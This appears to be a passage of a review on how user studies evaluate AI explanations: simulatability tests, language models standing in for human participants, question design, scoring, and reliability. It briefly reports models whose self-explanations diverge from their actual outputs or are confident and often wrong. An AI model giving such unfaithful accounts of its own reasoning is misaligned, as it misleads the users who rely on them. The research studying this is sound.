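Nobody can predict a news summary word for word, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) split each explanation into separate points. For example, if a model explains that a summary should include the key event, and the next article is about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, a reader can infer that the summary will mention the ceremony. People checked whether each point applied to the new article, then measured precision as the share of the points that appeared in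 the new summary.

The researchers compared news summaries with replies to people's medical questions. Students marked GPT-4 Turbo's outputs. In a larger evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo marked the outputs of three other models. The table shows precision.

| Model and marker | News: chain of thought | News: post-hoc | Medical: chain of thought | Medical: post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, marked by students | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
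| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, marked by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4, marked by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3, marked by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

All four models scored higher on news than on medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain a skill, such as picking out the main points of an article, better than they explain advice that relies on stored knowledge. A small change to a medical question can also change the advice completely. If someone reports chest pain during exercise, a model might suggest warming up properly, but if they also mention a new high-caffeine supplement, it may tell them to stop taking it.

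The method worked less well for medicine. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split 96% of the news explanations into points but only 57% of the medical ones. In one case it listed "possible heat-induced asthma", a possible cause, as a symptom the patient had reported. As a check, the researchers gave the model its original explanation and had it write new outputs, and precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the medical scores are low because the model departs from its explanations, not because of the method.

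The news scores are probably too high. Even without reading an explanation, most people would expect a summary to mention the key event, and again the study had no baseline to measure this. The students also ticked off the points they found in the finished output instead of predicting what it would contain. This measures whether a model follows its own explanation more directly than whether a reader understands it.

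The best kind of explanation depended on both the task and how the explanations were marked. In the larger evaluation, chains of thought were more precise for news and post-hoc explanations were more precise for medicine, for all three models. In the evaluation by students, post-hoc explanations did better on both tasks. The students marked only 15 explanations of each kind per task, and these came from a different model, so this result may be due to chance.

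### Predicting a robot's answers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, supplied the missing baseline by also testing users without explanations. In the first phase, 28 student volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, an answer from a "robot" (GPT-4) and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the second phase, they did this again but also saw the robot's explanation of its first answer.

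One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered "no" and explained that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight and that the ball would probably damage them. In the follow-up question, someone had altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. A reader of the explanation could expect "yes", because the shape and weight are now right, or "no", because the ball could still damage the Oscars.

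Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Hong and Roth describe the gain in accuracy as measurable, but with about 700 answers in each phase, the margin of error on a two-point change is roughly five points. All participants also completed the phase without explanations first, so practice could account for a gain this small. The rise in confidence is much larger, and the study gives little evidence that it was justified.

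Accuracy depended far more on the type of follow-up question than on the explanations. When the researchers replaced a word such as "all" with "some", people were right more than 80% of the time in both phases. When the follow-up began with an "if" that reversed a condition, as with the Oscars, they were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing. Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they contained a rule that clearly covered the follow-up. Explanations could also distract people, as when one participant read a comparison of mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous.

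Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 31 points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15. These gains exaggerate how much worse people are at using explanations, because the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. With one set of follow-up questions and GPT-4's chains of thought, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.9%. The share of questions it answered rose from 76.8% to 91.9%, while its accuracy on the ones it answered rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its scores would have been about 77.6% and 85.0%, which halves the gain.

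Palod and colleagues found another mismatch between opinion and performance, in error detection. Participants rated the model's full reasoning and summaries of that reasoning as the least helpful explanations for understanding how the model had reached an answer. Yet people who read the full reasoning tied for the highest accuracy at judging answers. Their study didn't include simulation, and Hong and Roth's didn't include error detection, so neither shows whether the same self-explanation helps the same person with both tasks.

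### Highlights against written reasons

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small language models answered questions about short passages. To find out which parts of a passage mattered, the researchers altered it piece by piece and recorded how the answer changed. They then put the most influential part into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had another language model reword it more fluently.

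A language model, GPT-5-mini, made all the predictions, and no people took part. The test had two phases. In the first, GPT-5-mini received the passage, a question, the small model's answer and a second question about the same passage, then predicted the small model's answer to the second question. In the second phase, it also received an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how much the explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

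| Explanation | Gain in percentage points, across the three models |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential parts, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A single word helped very little, probably because it lacks context. Quoting the sentence was much more useful than fluently rewording it. Chains of thought did far better than post-hoc explanations, although the two had been about equal in Hong and Roth's earlier study and in the one by Chen, Zhong and colleagues. This advantage may be specific to questions about a passage.

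Some of the benefit may also come from leakage. In one case, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which nearly reveals that the small model will decline to answer. Hong and Roth also showed GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another's answers. Reasoning from Llama, one of the three models, improved predictions of the other two by 18.2 points on average, compared with 20.3 points for those models' own reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the questions rather than about the model being predicted.

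Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a similar result with 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models made yes-or-no judgments about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. The follow-up cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids odd questions and needs less outside knowledge than turtles and sharks. Five other language models predicted the answers with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

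$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain and each $A$ is the predictors' accuracy. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has delivered 6 of a possible 20 points, so NSG is 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with NSG between 11% and 37%. The highest possible NSG was below 100% because the models' answers varied from run to run. For two models, Mayne and colleagues calculated the NSG of a predictor that always knew the most likely answer. The results were 78% and 91%, while the actual scores were about 35%, so unstable answers account for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

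Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. NSG had been between 30% and 36%, and it fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. They take the difference as evidence that models have access to information about themselves that outsiders lack. The difference is statistically reliable, but another model's explanation still provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Readers may be learning mostly how a sensible model would approach the case.

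Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

### Language models in place of people

Language models are cheap and don't get tired, so researchers increasingly use them in place of human participants. The case for this is strongest when the task is comparing texts. Chen, Zhong and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When the task was to infer answers from explanations, agreement with people was 0.49 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.50 between people. In the study of summaries and medical advice, GPT-4 Turbo agreed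 with the students about as well as they agreed with each other on news (0.61 compared with 0.54) and somewhat less well on medicine (0.65 compared with 0.74).

Agreement was much lower when people had to predict the robot's answers. Hong and Roth found that their language-model judge matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The match ranged from 30% to 82% depending on the kind of question. The problem also occurs outside explanations. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared 30 people with GPT-4o playing a participant, and found that biases and a lack of depth kept the model from accurately imitating people's behaviour.

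A language model standing in for a person can also succeed without using the explanation. Poché and colleagues found that their language-model test-takers often scored well with no explanation. They also compared two explanations of a model that sorts biographies by profession. One linked dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while the other listed "professor" and "Ph.D." as evidence against the dentist label. A person would surely find the first more useful, but the test-takers scored 0.712 with either. Explicitly telling them to imitate the model, rather than just classify the biographies, generally lowered their scores. The test-takers were fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations.

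However, stronger predictors don't always benefit more. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a test with five predictors of varying ability, in which two models explained their own mistakes and unusual behaviour. Their ordinary explanations didn't help any predictor. After the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weak predictors and hurt the strong ones, apparently because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. A test with only one predictor could therefore have found that the trained models' explanations helped or that they hurt, depending on which predictor was used.

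Even a substitute that does use the explanation may use it in a way that people can't. In an extreme example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues, a complete list of a model's internal numbers would let a computer reproduce every output, but a person could learn almost nothing from reading it. A long chain of thought is a milder case, since a language model can take it all in at once while a person skims or forgets the beginning. The neural network in SimEvals had a similar advantage over people on the furniture questions.

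Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, argue that substitutes may still rank explanations correctly even if their scores are wrong. They compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers that can still tell which of two rooms is warmer. Suppose people average $\mu_i$ with one explanation and $\mu_j$ with another, and a language model's averages are off by $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$. The order is safe if

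$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

So a large error doesn't change which of two explanations ranks higher if it is about the same for both. But differences between explanations are often small. In the drink-driving study by Warren and colleagues, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations and 59.0% with none. A language model that scored 20 points too high with the explanations and 26 points too high without them would get 83.6% and 85.0%, which reverses the order.

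Kenny and colleagues tested 14 language models on adapted versions of five human studies. In one of these studies, healthcare workers had used three kinds of dashboard to improve a model's accuracy. For 12 of the 14 language models, the ranking of the dashboards correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five of the correlations were clearly above zero. With three dashboards, a random ranking would correlate positively half the time.

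The human rankings can also be wrong. In Warren and colleagues' study, counterfactual explanations had a small lead over causal ones. That lead might be due to chance in who took part, in which case a language model that reproduced it would be reproducing an error. Kenny and colleagues recommend using substitutes alongside user studies, not instead of them.

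## Using several task types in one study

Waterschoot and colleagues had only weak evidence for their recommendation to use several types of task, but there are better arguments for it.

People use their understanding of a system for different purposes. A loan officer may want to know which applications a lending model will refuse, while an applicant wants to know what to change and an auditor looks for mistaken refusals. A simulation test measures the understanding that the loan officer needs, but not what the applicant or the auditor needs.

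Scores on one task can also help researchers interpret scores on another. In the bike-rental study, Kruschel and colleagues added the questions about the model and its errors because participants might have made good predictions from general knowledge of cycling.

Using several tasks also makes it easier to notice when a result, such as a bar chart's advantage on multiple-choice questions, depends on the question format. This works only if the formats differ, because three multiple-choice tasks would all have the same weakness.

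### Questions that an explanation can't answer

A mix of questions can show where people's understanding breaks down. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tested 316 people on a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Some participants saw feature weights calculated with SHAP. Others saw curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one feature took other values and the rest stayed the same. Everyone answered five questions about each of two new applicants, and neither explanation contained all the answers:

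| Question | Feature weights | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Which two features had the biggest impact on this score? | Answer | Can't tell |
| Did this feature's current value raise or lower the score? | Answer | Can't tell |
| Would the score rise or fall if this feature increased? | Can't tell | Answer |
| What could the applicant change to get a score of 50? | Can't tell | Answer |
| Does this pattern hold for all applicants? | Can't tell | Can't tell |

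All ten questions included the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of them. People who had only the feature weights got 67.6% of the answerable questions right but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. With the curves, people recognised 16.4% of the unanswerable questions.

Xuan and colleagues learned how this happens by interviewing nine other people. All nine took the steepness or shape of a curve as a sign of the feature's importance. Four assumed that a feature with a negative SHAP weight needed to increase, but SHAP doesn't show this, as the furniture example illustrated. If a counterfactual question offers only "rise" and "fall", people who reason this way would still be marked correct whenever they happened to pick the right answer.

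The researchers also built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that tells people when an explanation can't answer their question and then shows them one that can. Some participants practised with it before the test. Among participants shown curves, total accuracy was 72.0% after using the chatbot and 40.1% without it. The gain was 13.4 points on answerable questions and 44.2 points on unanswerable ones, so most of the improvement was in recognising when the explanation couldn't answer a question.

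The total could also have risen because people became more cautious. Someone who chose "cannot tell" every time would score 60%, well above the score of people who had only the curves. The separate scores rule out caution as the whole cause, because people who only became more cautious would have scored lower on the answerable questions.

### Could one task stand in for the others?

A single task would be enough for choosing between explanations if every task ranked them the same way. Lage and colleagues' comparison of similar rule sets gave some support for this. But LIME and SHAP, which differ from each other more than the rule sets do, each beat the other on a different task in the study of furniture prices and faulty training data. Researchers who plan many comparisons between similar explanations could run a pilot with several tasks and, if the rankings agree, continue with the quickest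 task.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues used only simulation, in which people predict the AI's output, in their study of wine, income and forest data. They defend this choice by calling understanding an AI's predictions a "necessary prerequisite" for working well with it, and they consider simulation basic to auditing, decision support and improving a model. Their argument is plausible for a loan officer who has to anticipate refusals. It is less convincing for people who want to change an output, because the people who edited hotel reviews successfully after seeing a word list were no better at predicting BERT's classifications. The same team used both prediction and slider tasks in their study of rules and weights, and concluded from earlier research that no type of explanation is always best.

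Arora and colleagues would replace simulation with editing, because their simulation scores didn't distinguish between explanations. Other simulation tests have distinguished between them, including Baer and colleagues' test with shifted shading. A single study may fail to find a difference because of the model, the amount of training or the number of questions, so such a result is weak evidence against the task itself.

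### Predicting an AI's decision and making your own

A more serious objection is that people behave differently in tests than when they make decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two situations using 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI classified each plate by whether its fat content was above a certain percentage. Its explanations either showed four plates it had rated as similar or listed the main ingredients it had detected. Some explanations revealed mistakes, such as labelling churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

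In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. They saw the true fat content of each plate, so they didn't need to know about nutrition. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help from the AI, 19 saw its recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw its recommendations with explanations. Everyone who saw explanations got similar plates as the explanation for half the photographs and ingredient lists for the other half.

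| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Own decision, AI right: correct | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision, AI wrong: correct | 63% | 48% |
| Own decision: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

When people predicted the AI's decisions, they scored about the same with both explanations, even on plates where the explanation was wrong (40% and 41%). But they trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates rather than ingredient lists, and 62% said they would prefer that version for judging fat content. When people made their own decisions, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 68% found them more helpful, but people were 15 percentage points less accurate with them when the AI was wrong. The three-point difference when the AI was right was not statistically significant. Buçinca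 and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results.

People's opinions reversed between the experiments, but the rankings by accuracy did not. The prediction task produced a tie and did not reveal a difference that mattered for decisions. This is a good reason not to rely on such tasks when an explanation is supposed to help people catch an AI's mistakes.

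Explanations helped with the decisions overall. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. The prediction experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations helped people predict the AI.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI from it, but can ignore it when making their own decision. Ingredient lists seemed to require more thought, and people may have accepted the AI's recommendation to avoid that effort. The researchers then asked 11 people to think aloud while making their own decisions. Eight preferred similar plates and ten found them easier to understand, much like the people in the prediction experiment. Perhaps talking about the explanations made them pay more attention, but the sample was too small and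 had too many graduate students to confirm this.

Other differences between the experiments may have contributed. The participants who predicted the AI's answers knew the true fat content and earned \$2 for about seven minutes, while those who made decisions earned \$5 for about ten minutes.

Adding a counterfactual task to the simulation task wouldn't solve the problem of effort, because both tasks force people to think about the system. An error-detection task that used the true fat content as its standard might have revealed the 15-point difference, but nobody tested this. When the goal is better decisions, the safest course is to include some real decisions without telling people to study the explanation.

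Other tasks are still useful when a study measures real decisions. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that counterfactual explanations giving a range of values helped people make decisions when shown alongside the AI's prediction, but that little of the understanding transferred. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) reply to Buçinca and colleagues that the measure should fit the system's goal. Joint accuracy is irrelevant for an applicant who wants to understand a refusal, because the applicant and the model aren't making a decision together.

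### Time, money and false positives

Using several task types makes the test longer. Two questions of each type take nearly 7 minutes and six of each would take about 20, based on the average times of people without explanations in the restaurant study. Counterfactual questions account for more than half of that time. At the £9 an hour that Waterschoot and colleagues paid, the test alone would cost about £820 for 271 people with six questions of each type, instead of £270 with two. This is affordable for many online studies but could be an obstacle in studies with doctors.

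More tasks also mean more statistical tests. Comparing three explanations in pairs on three tasks requires nine comparisons. If no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold would be

$$1 - 0.95^9 \approx 0.37$$

Researchers can use a stricter significance threshold, but then they need more participants. If they plan one comparison on each of three tasks and divide the threshold by three, they need about a third more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect.

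Naming one main outcome in advance avoids much of this problem. The other tasks can then provide exploratory results for a later study to check. Researchers who want to show a ranking difference have to plan to compare the effects on the two tasks directly, because a significant effect on one and a non-significant effect on the other don't establish that the effects differ. If the scores are independent, detecting a difference between two effects takes about twice as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size.

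### Writing the questions

Researchers should choose tasks by first considering what users will do with the explanation. The loan applicant's task should be to commit to a change before seeing the model's response. The auditor's task should be to find errors, and the question should state what counts as an error.

Scores are easier to compare when every task has the same number of answer options. Researchers can turn every task into yes-or-no questions, or give every task four options by showing four cases with their outputs and asking which output is wrong. Four-option questions are harder to guess correctly, though comparing four cases is a slightly different task from judging one. Three tasks can be given in six orders, and assigning equal numbers of people to each order keeps practice and tiredness from favouring any task.

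Open questions avoid the problem of answer options, but someone has to mark them. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, used six open questions and three multiple-choice ones to test whether people understood a dashboard about fairness in job recommendations. A pilot helped them avoid questions that almost everyone would get right or wrong. Two researchers independently marked a tenth of the open answers with substantial agreement (weighted kappa of 0.73), and one of them then marked the rest. The multiple-choice questions had at least four options plus "I don't know". Including "I don't know" reduces guessing, but cautious people will choose it more often than confident people with the same knowledge.

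Good questions also separate people who know the rule from people who believe something else. In this invented simulation question about five friends, four plausible rules each lead to a different restaurant:

| Restaurant | Ratings | Total | Ratings above 3 | Lowest | Highest | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Highest total |
| K | 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Most ratings above 3 |
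| L | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Highest lowest rating |
| M | 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Highest single rating |

If the system uses totals, only J is right, and a wrong answer suggests what the person believes instead. The same ratings work for error detection. Showing K as the recommendation would identify people who think the system counts ratings above 3, and showing M would identify those who think it looks for the highest single rating. A counterfactual question could include an option where the first friend cuts J from 4 to 2. This would drop J's total to 14, below L's 15, but would not change the recommendation under the other three rules.

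Researchers should also decide how to score the answers before seeing them. Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 people to choose the best age for claiming Social Security, the US state pension, in various scenarios. During practice, one group got informative explanations, another got "placebic" explanations that contained no new information, and a third got none. People were equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation, but those given informative ones did better on the test than those given placebic ones.

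The difference between informative explanations and no explanations was significant when measured in bonus payments (p = 0.036) but not when measured in years of error (p = 0.073). Each year of error cost a quarter of the bonus, so missing by four years cost as much as missing by eight. Both are reasonable ways to score the same answers, so a researcher who chose between them afterwards could report either conclusion. Preregistering the analysis, as Waterschoot and colleagues did, makes such a choice visible.

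### What an average hides

Suppose two explanations, P and Q, get these invented scores:

| | Simulation | Counterfactual | Error detection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The averages are equal, but a designer shouldn't be indifferent between the two. P is better for someone who needs to predict the system, and Q is better for someone who wants to change its output. A combined score gives each task's score $s_j$ a weight $w_j$:

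$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Doubling the weight of the counterfactual task gives P a score of $(0.80 + 2 \times 0.50 + 0.80)/4 = 0.65$ and Q about 0.69. Doubling the weight of simulation instead gives P 0.725 and Q 0.70. Which explanation scores higher therefore depends on the weights, and researchers have to choose them based on the intended use because the scores can't show which weights are right. If users need to be reasonably good at everything, the lowest of the three scores may be more informative than any average. Q's lowest score is 0.65, compared with 0.50 for P.

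Weighting the tasks equally is also a choice. Simulation and counterfactual questions have four answer options and error-detection questions have two, so correcting for guessing spreads out the error-detection scores more and gives that task more influence on the total. The correction changes the averages to 0.56 for P and 0.54 for Q.

The share of wrong outputs in a test also weights the overall score, as it did for the trusting and suspicious users. In the food study, the published averages imply that the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time. If those averages are exact, ingredient lists would have produced more correct decisions overall had the AI been wrong less than a sixth of the time, even though they made its mistakes harder to catch. Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations, as Buçinca and colleagues did, lets readers calculate overall accuracy for the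 error rate they expect.

### How reliable is a combined score?

A total is more useful if people who do well on some of the questions also tend to do well on the others. Cronbach's alpha is a common measure of this consistency. For $k$ questions it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the scores on question $i$ and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of people's totals. If answers to different questions are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances and alpha is 0. If the same people keep getting questions right, the totals spread out and alpha approaches 1. Researchers often look for at least 0.7.

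Waterschoot and colleagues didn't report alpha for their six questions, but their published figures allow a rough estimate. The combined score had a standard deviation of 0.25, which is 1.5 questions out of six, so the variance of the total is 2.25. A question that a share $p$ of people get right has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Using the average scores for each task (0.76, 0.53 and 0.86), the six variances add up to about 1.1, so

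$$\alpha \approx \frac{6}{5}\left(1 - \frac{1.1}{2.25}\right) \approx 0.6$$

This assumes the two questions of each type were equally hard. If they weren't, alpha would be somewhat higher. The three recommendation rules may also account for some of the spread in people's totals.

An alpha of 0.6 is low for judging individuals. It is less of a problem for comparing groups, where a larger number of people can make up for imprecise scores. More questions would help as well. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, the Spearman-Brown formula, tripling the number of similar questions gives

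$$\frac{3 \times 0.6}{1 + 2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.82$$

That would mean 18 questions, or the 20 minutes estimated earlier.

Judging by the same figures, scores on the different tasks appear only loosely related. The combined score varies more than it would if the three task scores were independent, by an amount that implies an average correlation of roughly 0.26. Two questions per task are too few to measure a person's ability well, which lowers the correlation, so the underlying abilities may be much more closely related. Researchers who want to know whether the tasks measure one ability or several need more questions of each type.

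Aiming for a high alpha can defeat the purpose of mixing task types, because the easiest way to raise alpha is to ask nearly the same question many times. That covers less of what people might need to know. A high alpha also doesn't prove that a test measures a single ability. It makes more sense to report alpha for each task as well as for the total, and to publish each task's scores whatever the alphas are.

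### Question sets since 2024

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared a fixed report with a system that let people choose which questions to ask about a model's income predictions. The 107 people in the analysis first judged ten cases from general knowledge. They then studied ten cases with explanations. After each one, they predicted the model's output for an altered version with the changes highlighted. Finally, they predicted the model's outputs for the original ten cases, without explanations.

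People who chose their own questions did significantly better on the final simulation test. The published statistics imply that a randomly chosen person from that group would outscore one from the report group about 65% of the time. But the groups didn't differ significantly on the counterfactual task, which used the altered cases. The highlighted changes and the recent explanation may have helped both groups enough to hide a difference. Mindlin and colleagues also excluded people who justified their answers with a feature the researchers had made up at random. This removes inattentive people, but also some who paid attention and misunderstood the model.

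To allow for differences in difficulty, they scored the tests with item response theory. In its simplest form, the chance that a person with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

If everyone answers the same questions, this model ranks people in the same order as their number of correct answers. It is more useful when people answer different questions, because it can put their scores on a common scale.

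Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, compared a chatbot with a dashboard for explaining predictions of heart disease. Participants answered six questions with each, about different patients, and the order of the two interfaces varied. They had to write "I cannot tell" if they couldn't find an answer. Only five of the ten participants gave valid responses, so the results are anecdotal, but they show why it is useful to score each type of question separately. With both interfaces, all five correctly reported a patient's prediction and the effect of changing one feature. When asked which feature had contributed most to a patient's prediction, four answered correctly with the chatbot, but with the dashboard all five instead named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

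The question about the patient's prediction also shows that similarly worded questions can set different tasks. It tested whether participants could look up the prediction, whereas a simulation question would have asked them to work it out. *SimXAI* (2026) describes a related comparison of two chatbots, in which 30 people answered nine questions about data, single predictions and counterfactuals. The study measured accuracy and the number of conversation turns people needed for each correct answer.

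In their questions about fairness, Verheyden and colleagues gave 16% of the marks to facts, 36% to simulation and 48% to explanations in people's own words. The median score after using the dashboard was only 43%, yet most of the 70 participants correctly identified the group that the system disadvantaged most. People could apparently find a bias without fully understanding how the dashboard measured it, and a single score for understanding would not have shown this.

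Verheyden and colleagues found no shared guidelines for writing such questionnaires. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 82 user studies and described a similar lack of agreement about what to measure and how. Most evaluations focus on understanding, trust and performance, but researchers define and measure these differently, and existing frameworks rarely include guidance on when to use each measure. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend choosing measures that suit the system and its intended users.
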